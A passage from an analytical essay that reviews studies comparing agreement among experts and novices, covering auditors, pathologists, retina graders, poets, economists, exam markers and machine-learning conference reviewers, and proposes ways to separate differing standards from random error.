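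The two research traditions also judge professionals by different standards. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition usually compare them with a statistical formula that makes the best possible use of the same information. Those in Klein's tradition compare them with the most successful people in the profession, often identified by asking colleagues. If clinicians' predictions correlate 0.3 with patients' outcomes, while novices' correlate 0.2 and a formula's 0.4, the clinicians will look competent when compared with novices but not when compared with the formula. Clinical psychologists have been compared with such formulas since the 1950s, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons and found the formulas more accurate in almost every one. Some professions may therefore be on the list of poor performers partly because researchers gave them a harder test.

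The agreement figures have a similar weakness, because each field's experts judged a different set of items. With the simplest form of the ICC, the auditors' agreement of 0.76 means that the variance of the items is 3.2 times the error variance, while the stockbrokers' 0.40 means that it is 0.67 times. The two groups could make equally large errors and still differ this much if the standard deviation of the auditors' cases were a little over twice that of the brokers' stocks. A researcher who writes audit cases can easily include some that are clearly sound and some that are clearly troubled, whereas the stocks in a broker's portfolio have probably already passed some selection.

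The response scale can matter too. In a forecasting study by Wright and colleagues, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated with probabilities than with odds. A profession that answered on an unfamiliar scale would look worse than one that used its everyday terms.

Some of the underlying studies were also very small. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic studied two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks based on 11 factors. Two brokers were enough for his purpose, which was to describe how each used the information, and he found that the importance of one factor often depended on the values of others. But two brokers provide only one correlation, which reveals little about how well stockbrokers in general agree.

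The theory nevertheless remains influential. Larrick and Feiler see a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making emerges only under specifiable conditions, and Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, again used task characteristics to explain why skill differs between fields. But the theory does not predict how much more experts will agree than novices. A good checklist may improve agreement among beginners as much as among specialists, and a clear physical difference between two samples may be obvious to anyone. A field could therefore have every favourable feature and still show little difference in agreement between the two groups.

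### When a field does not need its experts to agree

Livestock judges are on the list of good performers although their agreement of 0.50 is closer to the clinical psychologists' than to the auditors'. Their inclusion makes sense because Shanteau's theory is about competence, which he judged largely by signs other than agreement, such as the swine judges' very high consistency. The favourable features can make each judge consistent and discerning without making all judges prefer the same animal.

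Decision researchers often seemed perplexed by large and persistent disagreements between experts, but Shanteau pointed out in *What does it mean when experts disagree?* (2001) that people had historically viewed such disagreements as necessary. He argued that disagreement should be expected when problems are complex, poorly structured, uncertain and still changing. Experts spend much of their time on such problems because people rarely need an expert for the easy ones.

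Some fields depend on disagreement. Scientists often expect to disagree, and they use their disputes to find gaps in what they know. A patient who asks for a second opinion wants a doctor who might disagree with the first. In auditing, opposite conclusions about the same accounts are a problem in a way that rival scientific theories may not be, because investors rely on different firms to apply the same accounting standards.

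But this view could excuse almost any disagreement, including disagreement caused by incompetence. Measuring consistency helps to tell the cases apart, because experts who disagree over aims or theories should each still give much the same verdict when they see the same item again. The swine judges pass this test, but the defence is weaker for wine judges. They may well differ in taste, but their average consistency is low, so some of their disagreement is random error, which isn't useful in any field.

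## Fields in which specialists agree more than novices

Auditors agree with one another more closely than accounting students do when judging the same cases. In 1987 Richard Ettenson, James Shanteau and Jack Krogstad gave 32 cases to two groups of professional auditors and one group of students. The participants judged how material an accounting item was, meaning how likely it was to influence someone relying on the accounts. The average correlation between two participants' judgments was 0.66 among the students, and 0.76 and 0.83 in the two groups of auditors.

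The professionals probably agreed more because they relied on the same cue, and perhaps also because they were more consistent. Each relied mainly on one cue, and their correlation could hardly have reached 0.83 if each had chosen a different one, unless those cues rose and fell together. Less noise alone could also produce such a gap. If all the judges weighted the cues identically, the formula for two symmetric judges would give a correlation of 0.66 for a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.5, and 0.83 for a ratio of about 0.2.

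The auditors may have learned that cue as a convention. A common rule of thumb treats an error as material if it exceeds about 5% of pre-tax income, and two auditors who know the rule will look at the same number first. The study did not check accuracy, so it cannot show whether the professionals' shared emphasis improved their judgments.

### Cancer grades

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the Gleason score, which adds together grades for the two main patterns of growth. *Interobserver reproducibility of Gleason grading of prostatic carcinoma* (2001) reports how ten specialists in urologic pathology scored 46 biopsies. When the researchers sorted the scores into four groups (2–4, 5–6, 7 and 8–10), each specialist's kappa with the others was between 0.47 and 0.64. At least seven of the ten gave scores in the same group for 38 biopsies.

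In a companion paper, Lane, Johnson and colleagues (2001) sent those 38 biopsies to 41 general pathologists in the US state of Georgia. The general pathologists' kappa was 0.435, lower than that of any of the specialists. They had the easier task, because the researchers had removed the eight biopsies that divided the specialists most, such as those on the border between two patterns. The easier task makes the gap more convincing, although removing those biopsies may also have changed the mix of grades, which affects kappa.

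When the general pathologists erred, they tended to undergrade. They did so 47% of the time when the specialists' consensus was 5–6 or 7, and 25% of the time when it was 8–10. Because they undergraded only about half of the readings, they often disagreed with each other; had they all undergraded consistently, their agreement would have remained high. If 47% of the pathologists undergraded each biopsy in the 7 group and 53% did not, two of them would choose the same group at most about half the time.

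Training probably explains part of the difference. Among the general pathologists' characteristics, having learned Gleason grading at a meeting or course had the most significant association with better agreement. This does not prove that the courses improved agreement, because people who choose to attend them may also be more interested in grading. It also does not show that the better-trained pathologists were more accurate, because "undergrading" here means giving a lower grade than the specialists did. Checking accuracy would require patients' outcomes, which Einhorn used in his Hodgkin's study.

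### Retinal images

Diabetes can damage the retina, and graders look for this damage in photographs of the back of the eye. Ruamviboonsuk, Teerasuwanajak and colleagues (2006), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Single-Field Digital Fundus Images*, had twelve people read the same 400 photographs. They were three retina specialists, three general ophthalmologists, three ophthalmic nurses and three ophthalmic photographers. Two months later the specialists read the images again, this time together, and settled on a consensus for each. The kappas were:

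| | Severity of retinopathy | Macular oedema (swelling) | Need for referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| All twelve readers with one another | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Specialists with their later consensus | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| All twelve readers with that consensus | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The specialists agreed with one another more than the members of any of the other three groups did. How much more is less clear, because the figures for all twelve readers include disagreement between professions as well as within them. For example, three nurses might agree quite well with one another but differ systematically from three photographers.

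Special preparation for the study cannot explain why the specialists agreed more, because they and the general ophthalmologists received no extra training, while the nurses and photographers had taken a two-day course in reading such images a month earlier. The specialists' years of earlier training in the same field may have given them common standards, less random error in their grading, or both, but these figures cannot separate the two effects.

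*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) later found almost no gap between three retina specialists and three general ophthalmologists on 1,813 images. It reported how closely each person agreed with a reference grade, not how closely the members of each group agreed with one another. On a five-point severity scale, the weighted kappas were 0.82, 0.80 and 0.91 for the specialists and 0.84, 0.80 and 0.82 for the general ophthalmologists.

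Even the small difference between these averages, 0.84 and 0.82, may be partly due to the reference grades. The same three specialists set those grades by discussing every image on which they initially disagreed. Their first readings therefore influenced the grades that the researchers later compared them with, while the ophthalmologists had no such influence.

The discussions also showed that the specialists had disagreed because they drew the boundaries between grades differently. Many disputes disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. For macular oedema, some had counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of vision, although the study's protocol specified one, so two specialists could see the same deposit and give different verdicts.

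The specialists' initial majority had also missed some disease, putting 25 of the 210 images that they eventually graded as moderate or worse into a milder category. Neither retinal study had a reference independent of its specialists. Krause and colleagues suggest using optical coherence tomography, which scans the retina in cross-section, to help establish the truth about macular oedema.

### Naming manioc plants

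The anthropologist James Boster led Aguaruna people in Peru through gardens of manioc, a starchy root they grow in many varieties, and asked them what kind each plant was. As Romney and colleagues recount, he took agreement with others as a sign of knowledge and concluded that women knew more than men.

Boster inferred knowledge from agreement, so on its own his result would be circular as evidence that knowledge produces agreement. But Aguaruna women do most of the manioc growing, which is an independent reason to regard them as the experts. Boster also tested people twice and found that those who agreed most with the group on the first test were the most consistent with themselves on the second.

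Cultural consensus theory predicts this pattern. When there are many possible names, guesses rarely match, so two people who each know 90% of the plants will give the same name for about 81% of them, while two who each know 50% will match on about 25%. If they guess afresh on a second test, each person in the first pair will repeat about 90% of their own answers, and each person in the second pair about 50%. Someone with a private but stable set of names would have repeated their own answers while disagreeing with everyone else. The strong correlation between agreeing with others and repeating one's own answers suggests that few people were like this, and that the less knowledgeable guessed more.

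Women in the same kin and residential groups also agreed with one another more than unrelated women did, as one would expect if they had learned the names from the same people. Nobody checked the answers against an independent identification of the plants, though usage partly determines which name is correct.

### Poems and stories

Researchers often measure creativity by having experts independently rate a set of works, using their own sense of what is creative, and averaging the ratings. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) tested whether nonexperts could replace the experts. Ten published poets and 106 college students rated the creativity of 205 very short science-fiction poems by other students. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) made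 the same comparison for 203 short stories, with ten published writers as the experts.

Both studies report Cronbach's alpha, which is not the same as Krippendorff's. It estimates how reliable a panel's average rating is, so it rises with the number of raters. The researchers therefore adjusted the students' figures to a panel of ten. The same conversion, run down to a panel of one, gives the typical correlation between two individual raters:

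| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, ten experts | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Alpha, ten students | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between two experts | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Correlation between two students | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Correlation between the experts' and students' average ratings | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The paper on poems reports an alpha of 0.83 for the poets before the adjustment and 0.80 after it, although there were already ten poets. The higher figure implies a correlation of 0.33 between two poets. On either figure, two published poets agreed only weakly about which poems were creative, and alpha is fairly high largely because it describes the average of ten poets' ratings.

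The students' ratings were much noisier in both studies, but random error cannot explain why their average ratings of poems correlated only 0.22 with the poets'. The average of more than 100 students is very reliable, with an alpha above 0.92, and correcting for the remaining noise in both averages raises the correlation only to 0.25. The students evidently shared some standards for poems, but these had little to do with the poets'. On stories the corrected correlation is 0.77, so the students' shared standards were much closer to the writers'.

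Kaufman and colleagues suggest that students know fiction better than poetry. If so, familiarity brought the students' average ratings closer to the experts' without making students agree more with one another, since the correlation between two students' ratings was about 0.1 for both fiction and poetry.

Some of the noise in the students' ratings may have come from carelessness. They took part for course credit and were told to spread the poems roughly evenly over a scale from 1 to 6, which should have produced an average of about 3.5, but their average was 4.47. The highest average rating for a single poem was 6.88, which is impossible on that scale, so either some students used the wrong scale or the data contain errors. A more motivated lay panel might have come closer to the poets' level of agreement.

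People with intermediate knowledge seem to agree more than novices but less than experts. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study of theatre in which enthusiasts' reliability fell between that of the other two groups. In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) concluded that novices may be poor raters of creativity, while "quasi-experts" could be a workable compromise.

Neither study checked accuracy, and it is hard to see how either could have, because the method makes experts the final arbiters of what counts as creative in their field. Kaufman and colleagues nevertheless accept that experts may apply inappropriate standards or share a biased agenda. They also note that a film studio might predict ticket sales better by asking ordinary filmgoers.

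### Economists and the public

Economists agree with one another more than members of the public do on most economic questions, but not all. In a 1996 survey, 250 economists with doctorates and 1,510 members of the American public answered the same questions. Caplan (2001), in *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, reports each group's average answer and standard deviation for 37 of the questions. A smaller standard deviation means a group's answers were closer together.

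The standard deviation of answers averaged 0.59 for the economists and 0.69 for the public. The economists' answers varied less than the public's on 24 questions and more on 13, though by only 0.01 on three of the 13. The economists were almost unanimous that new technology in the workplace is good for the economy, with a standard deviation of 0.14 against the public's 0.76. They were more divided than the public on whether tax cuts are good for the economy, at 0.87 against 0.74.

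On 11 of the 13 exceptions, the public's average lay closer to one end of the scale than the economists' did. The public largely agreed, for example, that petrol prices were too high, that new jobs were mostly badly paid and that the federal deficit was a major reason the economy was not doing better. Economists gave more mixed answers. When nearly everyone in a group chooses the same extreme answer, the standard deviation has to be small, whatever the reason for the choice. Lay people can therefore agree more than experts when most of them hold a belief that experts doubt.

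On other questions the economists shared a theory. About 89% of them, but only 27% of the public, attributed a recent rise in petrol prices at least partly to supply and demand and not just to oil companies' pursuit of profit. Shared politics is less likely to explain the economists' distinctive views. After allowing for other characteristics, Caplan found that conservatives were closer than liberals to the economists' position on nine questions and further from it on seven. More educated members of the public were closer to the economists on 19 questions and further away on two.

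This pattern may arise because educated people know some of what economists know, or because universities teach a common outlook. Caplan compared the public's views with those of economists, not with an independent set of correct answers. In *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (2002), he rejected the hypothesis that economists' self-serving bias alone explains the gap, which makes their view more credible but does not establish that it is right.

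The economist Dan Klein objected in 2013 that agreement about particular mechanisms is unsurprising, and that people care more about whether economists agree on policy. He and two colleagues had asked 299 economics professors about 17 policy reforms, and he saw a consensus on perhaps four, including international trade. The survey had no lay comparison group, so it cannot show whether economists agree less than the public about these reforms. Policy questions also depend on values, so two economists who expect the same effects from a higher minimum wage may still disagree about whether to raise it.

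### Agreement learned in training

Specialists who trained together can agree because they acquired the same mistakes. Suppose that each grader's score is the sum of an item's true quality, an error shared by everyone from the same school, and a personal error. Let true quality have a variance of 1. Novices have no school, and their personal errors have a variance of 2. Training halves the personal error to 1 but adds a school error with a variance of 1. If these components are independent, the correlations are:

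| | Novices | Specialists from one school |
|---|---|---|
| Between two graders | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Between one grader and true quality | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Between the average of ten graders and true quality | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Training has doubled agreement without making any individual more accurate. A panel of ten specialists is less accurate than a panel of ten novices, because averaging cancels personal errors but not the error the specialists all learned from their school. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude the opposite.

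Very little training may be enough to align graders. Kaufman and colleagues describe an experiment by Dollinger and Shafran in which five people with backgrounds in psychology received brief training based on artists' ratings of similar work. They then rated 20 drawings, and their ratings closely matched those of five artists, with coefficients of 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for overall creativity. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may not explain all of the match. But people can learn to reproduce a panel's ratings, including any errors, much faster than they could become artists.

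The researchers recruited the poets through a website for alumni of a poetry workshop. The poets may have agreed because practice had sharpened their judgment or because the workshop had taught them to admire the same kind of poem. Recruiting poets from several unconnected workshops would help to separate these explanations. In the model, grades from two specialists from different schools correlate at only 0.33, no better than grades from two novices, so a sharp fall in agreement across workshops would suggest that much of the original agreement was specific to the one workshop. If agreement stayed high, common skill would be more plausible, although different workshops can teach the same error.

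## Fields in which specialists agree no more than novices, or less

Training does not always make specialists agree more. Novices who know only one way to judge something will agree if they all use it, while specialists know several ways and may choose different ones. Specialists may also agree no more than novices because their standards differ, because experience has taught them little about the task, because good instructions have brought the novices up to their level, or because the items are too alike for anyone to tell apart. Few studies have measured agreement within both groups, so some of the evidence is indirect and concerns accuracy or closeness to a senior examiner.

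### Novices who share an obvious cue

In 1989, Boster and Johnson asked commercial fishermen and novices to sort ocean fish into whatever groups seemed natural. Medin, Ross and colleagues report in *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish* that the fishermen's groups matched scientific taxonomy less closely than the novices' groups. They suggest that the fishermen may have been sorting partly by their goals. A fisherman might group two unrelated species because both sell for a good price, but a novice has little to go on except appearance, and related species tend to look alike.

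This result compares each group with the taxonomy, so it is only indirect evidence of agreement within the groups. If the novices' groupings were all close to the taxonomy, they cannot have differed much from one another. The fishermen matched the taxonomy less closely, and they may have sorted in many different ways or all used the same commercial categories.

Research on other living things also suggests that novices rely on simpler cues. Lynch, Coley and Medin asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 kinds of tree by how good an example of a tree each was. Novices went by familiarity, while experts went mainly by height and weediness. Novices from the same town would probably know the same trees and so give similar ratings. Medin and colleagues describe American students who sorted mammals largely by size, whereas the Itza' Maya of Guatemala, who know the local animals far better,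 used a broader range of physical and ecological features.

Specialists can draw on richer knowledge than novices and still use it in different ways. Landscapers sorted trees by the purposes they serve, while park maintenance workers sorted them much as taxonomists do. Medin and colleagues compared two groups of fishing experts in Wisconsin, Menominee Indians and European Americans, who mostly had decades of experience and fished for much the same species by the same methods. The European Americans tended to sort fish by goals and the Menominee by ecology. Further experiments suggested that both groups knew much the same facts but organised them differently. As with the essay experts who favoured different cues, such differences can cancel the agreement that experts gain from being more consistent.

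Expertise increases agreement when the experts' goals fit the obvious grouping. Birdwatchers want to identify species, and Medin and colleagues report that experts' groupings of birds matched scientific taxonomy better than novices' did. A client who wants experts to agree should therefore tell them what the judgment is for, because cooks and biologists mean different things by "similar".

### Experts with different standards

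Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, gave 109 research-active mathematicians a short purported proof from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Overall, those who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it.

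Different standards are a more natural explanation for the disagreement than careless reading alone, which would be unlikely to divide readers along the line between pure and applied mathematics. Every written proof leaves some steps to the reader, and people in different branches may have learned to leave out different ones. This would also explain the difference in confidence, because a reader who rejects a proof can point to a particular gap, while a reader who accepts it has only failed to find one.

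The experiment used a single argument and no novices, so it does not show that mathematicians agree less than students. Students could well agree more if most of them missed a questionable step in the argument. For example, if 60% of mathematicians and 90% of students accepted an argument, two mathematicians chosen at random would agree 52% of the time, and two students 82% of the time.

Despite this result, mathematicians can agree on what has been proved. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The participants disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but strongly agreed that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. They regarded the two disputed arguments as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently. Mathematicians can also agree that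 a theorem is true but disagree about whether an argument for it is complete.

Mathematicians disagree about the qualities of a proof. *As Thurston Says* describes a survey by Inglis and Aberdein in which 112 mathematicians judged how well twenty adjectives described one proof. The mathematicians fell into three groups. One rated the proof high on aesthetics, precision and utility, another rated it high only on utility, and the third rated it low on everything. Group membership was not significantly related to research area or career stage, so an editor who recruited only senior mathematicians, or only specialists in one area, could not count on a panel with a common view.

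### Experience that adds little skill

If practitioners do not become more accurate with experience, greater accuracy cannot bring their judgments closer together. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, combined studies of how experience affects the accuracy of judgments about patients, such as diagnoses. Before then, researchers had generally concluded that accuracy does not improve with education, training or experience, although clinicians believed that it does.

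The meta-analysis found that more experienced clinicians were slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, in research from 1970 to 1996. Research published between 1997 and 2010, covering 6,685 clinicians, gave almost the same figure, 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.26. An effect of 0.12 means that a randomly chosen more experienced clinician will be more accurate than a randomly chosen less experienced one about 53% of the time.

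An improvement this small would hardly affect agreement. Suppose that less experienced clinicians get about 65% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, and that accuracy varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Experience then raises accuracy to 66.2%. If errors are independent, agreement between two clinicians rises from 54.5% to 55.2%, a difference that almost no study would be large enough to detect.

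The averages may understate what training does for complete beginners, because many of the studies compared clinicians who differed only modestly in experience. One of the largest effects in the meta-analysis, 1.71 standard deviations, came from a 1988 study by Lambert and Wertheimer that compared people with no clinical experience to people with a great deal. With an effect of that size, the experienced person would be more accurate 89% of the time. Much of the gain may therefore come early, as people go from no experience to some. A hospital would gain little by choosing a psychologist with twenty-five years' practice over one with five, but either would probably be more accurate than someone with no clinical experience.

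These figures measure accuracy, and shared training or selective feedback can change how much clinicians agree without changing how accurate they are. The meta-analysis gives a reason why experience need not raise agreement, but only a study that compared pairs of clinicians could show whether it does.

### Instructions that replace expertise

Exam boards need thousands of markers and often cannot find enough teachers, so they have tested whether other people can do the work. For *Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Marking?*, Royal-Dawson and Baird recruited 57 markers for a national English test taken by 14-year-olds in 2003. The markers were English graduates with no teaching or marking experience, trainee teachers, teachers with at least three years' experience, and experienced teachers who had also marked the test before.

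All four groups had two days' training, practised under a supervisor, and received feedback on a sample of their marking. They then marked the same 98 pupils' papers, and the researchers compared their marks with the chief marker's. The correlations are averages for each group. Pupils' marks also placed them at one of six levels.

| | English graduates | Trainee teachers | Teachers | Experienced markers |
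|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of markers | 17 | 16 | 15 | 9 |
| Correlation with chief marker, whole test | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation, Shakespeare reading task | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Correlation, Shakespeare writing task | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Same level as chief marker | 59% | 61% | 63% | 59% |

The correlations did not differ significantly between the groups on the general reading and writing sections. But graduates did significantly worse than experienced markers on both Shakespeare tasks, and trainee teachers did significantly worse on the Shakespeare reading task. These differences affected the correlations for the whole test, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they awarded the right level or in how far their marks were from the chief marker's.

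The study compared markers with the chief marker, so it shows only indirectly how closely they agreed with one another. If their departures from the chief marker's scores were independent, two graduates' scores would correlate at about 0.79 on the whole test, and two experienced markers' scores at about 0.85. On the Shakespeare writing task, the correlations would be 0.55 and 0.64. The true figures could be higher if markers shared habits, such as leniency towards fluent prose.

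Suto and Nadas, in *The 'Marking Expertise' projects*, compared examiners who had taught and marked with graduates who had done neither, on GCSE maths and physics questions. The two groups' accuracy differed significantly on one of the twenty maths questions and two of the thirteen physics questions, and the differences were small. In 33 comparisons at the 5% level, one or two significant differences would be expected by chance alone.

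Instruction seems to explain much of the graduates' accuracy. Each group met its principal examiner to review and discuss its marking, and this improved the graduates' accuracy much more than the experts'. The graduates improved most on questions that required evaluation or close scrutiny of the answer, where they also had the most room to improve. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?* cites a study of biology examiners in which such a meeting alone had little effect on experienced examiners.

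All the markers in the maths and physics study had a degree in the subject, so it could not show whether subject knowledge was necessary. Suto and Nádas (2008), in *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, therefore extended the comparison to people without one. Five groups of seven to nine markers each marked 50 answers to each of 23 biology questions, and the researchers counted how often they gave exactly the same mark as the principal examiner:

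| Markers | Same mark as principal examiner |
|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 94% |
| Biology teachers new to marking | 92% |
| Biology graduates | 89% |
| Graduates in other subjects | 88% |
| People without a degree | 87% |

Thirteen of the questions needed only simple strategies, such as matching a letter or looking for a particular word, and every group marked these almost perfectly. Nearly all the difference between groups came from the ten complex questions. If the groups were equally accurate on the simple questions, the overall gap of seven percentage points between examiners and non-graduates corresponds to about 16 points on the complex ones.

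Weaker markers in the biology study also got more training, because anyone who missed the required accuracy on a first trial sample of ten answers per question marked a second one. The results therefore describe the groups after training had partly reduced the differences between them.

Meadows and Billington's *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* compared the GCSE English marking of 97 examiners, 81 trainee teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates from other disciplines. The groups were equally accurate overall, but the examiners marked more consistently than the undergraduates. QCA, which oversaw England's curriculum tests, reported in *Research into marking quality* (2009) that a commissioned study by the same two researchers found no justifiable reason to consider examiners' backgrounds in recruitment. QCA still gave priority to qualified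 teachers who had taught the relevant age group.

Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest assigning questions to markers according to how completely the mark scheme can list acceptable answers and how closely the question depends on a particular course. If the scheme is exhaustive, trained people without subject knowledge, or even machines, can mark the question. If the criteria have to be vague, markers need to know the subject, and if the question also depends heavily on what pupils were taught, they should be teachers. This would explain why the Shakespeare tasks were harder for graduates to mark, since they presumably knew the plays but not what to expect of a 14-year-old who had studied them in class. The researchers offer this as an interpretation, and two tasks from one test cannot confirm it.

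In biology, a marker's highest level of education in any subject predicted accuracy better than their highest level in biology, and biology graduates matched the principal examiner only one percentage point more often than other graduates. Suto and Nádas think the most likely explanation is that successful marking depends on following instructions and interpreting the mark scheme as its author intended. General academic ability may be enough for that, at least for school-level biology.

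The novices in these studies relied on the expertise of whoever wrote the mark scheme. The studies also defined accuracy as closeness to a senior examiner's marks, so a marker who reproduced the examiner's mistakes would count as perfectly accurate. Instructions can therefore replace expertise in the people who apply a standard, but setting the standard still requires it. Instructions also work better in some cases than others. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* (Bramley, 2009) summarises earlier research in which examiners agreed more on structured questions than on essays, and more when the mark scheme was less subjective.

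### Items of nearly equal quality

Machine-learning conferences assign several reviewers to each submitted paper, and the reviewers range from professors to doctoral students. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, compared two pools of reviewers at one of the largest conferences. The organisers had invited 2,057 people, mostly established researchers, and another 1,176 had volunteered when they submitted their own papers. Doctoral students made up 70% of the volunteers and 12% of the invited reviewers.

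The researchers measured agreement by checking whether two reviewers from the same pool, who had both reviewed the same two papers, gave the higher score to the same paper. They compared the pools separately on novelty, technical quality, potential impact and clarity, and found no significant difference in agreement on any of them.

The test was too small to show that the two pools had the same rate of agreement. Depending on the criterion, it included 276 to 286 comparisons among invited reviewers but only 37 to 49 among volunteers. If the true rate of agreement was around 70%, the volunteers' figure would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test would usually have missed a real difference of ten points between the pools. Reviewers' separate rankings also showed no difference, but they provided only 56 comparisons among volunteers.

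Many of the papers may also have been too similar in quality for experience to matter much. Suppose that a senior reviewer's scores contain random error with a variance of 1 and a junior reviewer's contain twice as much. If errors and quality are normally distributed, the chance that two reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(ICC) / π

Like the ICC itself, this chance depends heavily on how much the papers differ:

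| Variance in the papers' quality | Two senior reviewers agree | Two junior reviewers agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 6 points |
| 0.25 | 56% | 54% | 3 points |

The senior reviewers have the same advantage in both rows, but detecting it among the more similar papers would take more than 4,000 independent comparisons per group.

Shah and colleagues found that reviewers agreed on the order of the 30% of the conference's papers with the highest average scores hardly more often than they would by chance. The conference accepted 23.7% of submissions, so most of the decisions about which good papers to accept fell within this group. In the previous year's conference, the equivalent group made up 45% of papers.

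Two features of the method may exaggerate the randomness. The researchers searched many ranges of papers for the largest one with near-random agreement and required only 100 comparisons in each, so a range with true agreement of 60% could have qualified by chance. They also ranked the papers by the same scores they used to measure agreement. Among papers with similar averages, a high score from one reviewer tends to go with a low score from another, which reduces agreement even if both reviewers are good judges. There were too few comparisons among the top papers to test whether senior and junior reviewers differed there. Similarity in quality is therefore a plausible but untested explanation for the lack of a difference between the pools.

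Other conference data also show low agreement, but they don't compare levels of expertise. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that, for two papers at the same conference, a second set of reviews favoured the same paper as the first 61.0% of the time. Different people often reviewed the two papers, so some of the disagreement reflects differences in how severe the reviewers were. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, formerly NIPS, repeated a 2014 experiment by sending 10% of submissions to two independent committees, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees disagreed on 23% of these papers, according to *APRES* (2026). Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%.

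A lenient measure can make the same reviewers appear to agree well. *DeepInstructor* (2026) analysed 112,001 pairs of reviewers who had scored the same paper. The rank correlation between their scores was only 0.18, although 80% of the pairs were within two points of each other. *DeepInstructor* treats the 80% as evidence that reviewers agree within a reasonable range. But if scores are roughly normally distributed with the same spread, about 76% of pairs would be within two points even if their scores were uncorrelated.

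Junior reviewers may also make up for inexperience with effort. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), 134 people, mostly students with little reviewing experience, each reviewed an unpublished paper. The researchers invited the 52 who wrote the best reviews to join the 3,012 regular reviewers of ICML 2020, a large conference. Senior organisers who did not know which group a reviewer belonged to gave the newcomers' reviews an average rating of 2.26 out of 3 and the regular reviewers' 2.08.

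The newcomers had advantages besides enthusiasm: they had passed a reviewing test, received mentoring, had 3.0 papers each to review instead of 5.4, and got papers that better matched their interests. The experiment measured the quality of reviews, not agreement, but it suggests that senior and junior reviewers may differ in more than skill. If professors review in a hurry and students take a weekend, the professors could agree with each other only as closely as the students do, even though the professors know more.

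### Telling the causes apart

Having everyone grade the same items twice measures their consistency. Dividing agreement by consistency then helps to separate different standards from random error, as it did for the swine judges. Suppose that experts and novices both have an agreement of 0.50, but the experts' consistency is 0.90 and the novices' is 0.55. The experts' weightings match at only 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56, so their disagreement is mostly about what matters. The novices' weightings match at 0.91, so they share a standard but apply it erratically. Low consistency among the experts, as in wine judging, would point to random error instead.

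If experts do have different standards, the next step is to look for groups that share a standard, either by factor analysis or by comparing graders from different branches of the field. For example, pure mathematicians should agree more with one another than with applied mathematicians. Another test is to have graders settle on an explicit definition, as the retina specialists did. If they still disagree afterwards, they must differ in something other than the definition.

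To find out whether novices share a surface cue, the researcher can measure the cue and remove its effect statistically. Suppose that two novices' essay marks correlate 0.60 with each other and 0.75 with the length of the essay. Among essays of the same length, the expected correlation between their marks is

(0.60 − 0.75²) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0.09

Almost all the novices' agreement came from essay length. A more direct check is to have both groups grade essays of equal length. The novices' agreement should then nearly disappear, while the experts' should fall much less if they were judging other qualities.

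Only reference answers can show whether experience has improved accuracy. If experts and novices are about equally accurate over a wide range of items, experience has probably added little to the skill. If the experts are much more accurate but agree no more, the novices must have more errors in common. For instance, suppose two experts agree on 68% of yes-or-no items, as do two novices, but each expert is right 80% of the time and each novice 60%. With independent errors, the experts would still agree on 68% of items but the novices on only 52%, so error consistency is 0 for the experts and (0.68 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.33 for the novices.

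A study can measure the effect of instructions by having some members of each group grade with a rubric and others without one. If experts agree more than novices only when grading without the rubric, the instructions have probably made up for the novices' lack of training. Studies should also report results separately for each type of question, because an average over 13 simple questions and 10 complex ones can hide a large gap between experts and novices on the complex ones.

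If the papers being graded are similar in quality, the researcher should add some that are clearly better and some that are clearly worse. This should raise agreement in both groups, and raise it more among experts if they really are more precise. If the experts still show no advantage, the similarity of the papers was not hiding one. The researcher should also check how widely each grader spreads scores over the scale. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) points out that scores will match closely if most evaluators lazily choose the middle of the scale. Graders who do this will agree just as closely on papers that differ greatly in quality.

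## Expert and lay graders of AI outputs compared

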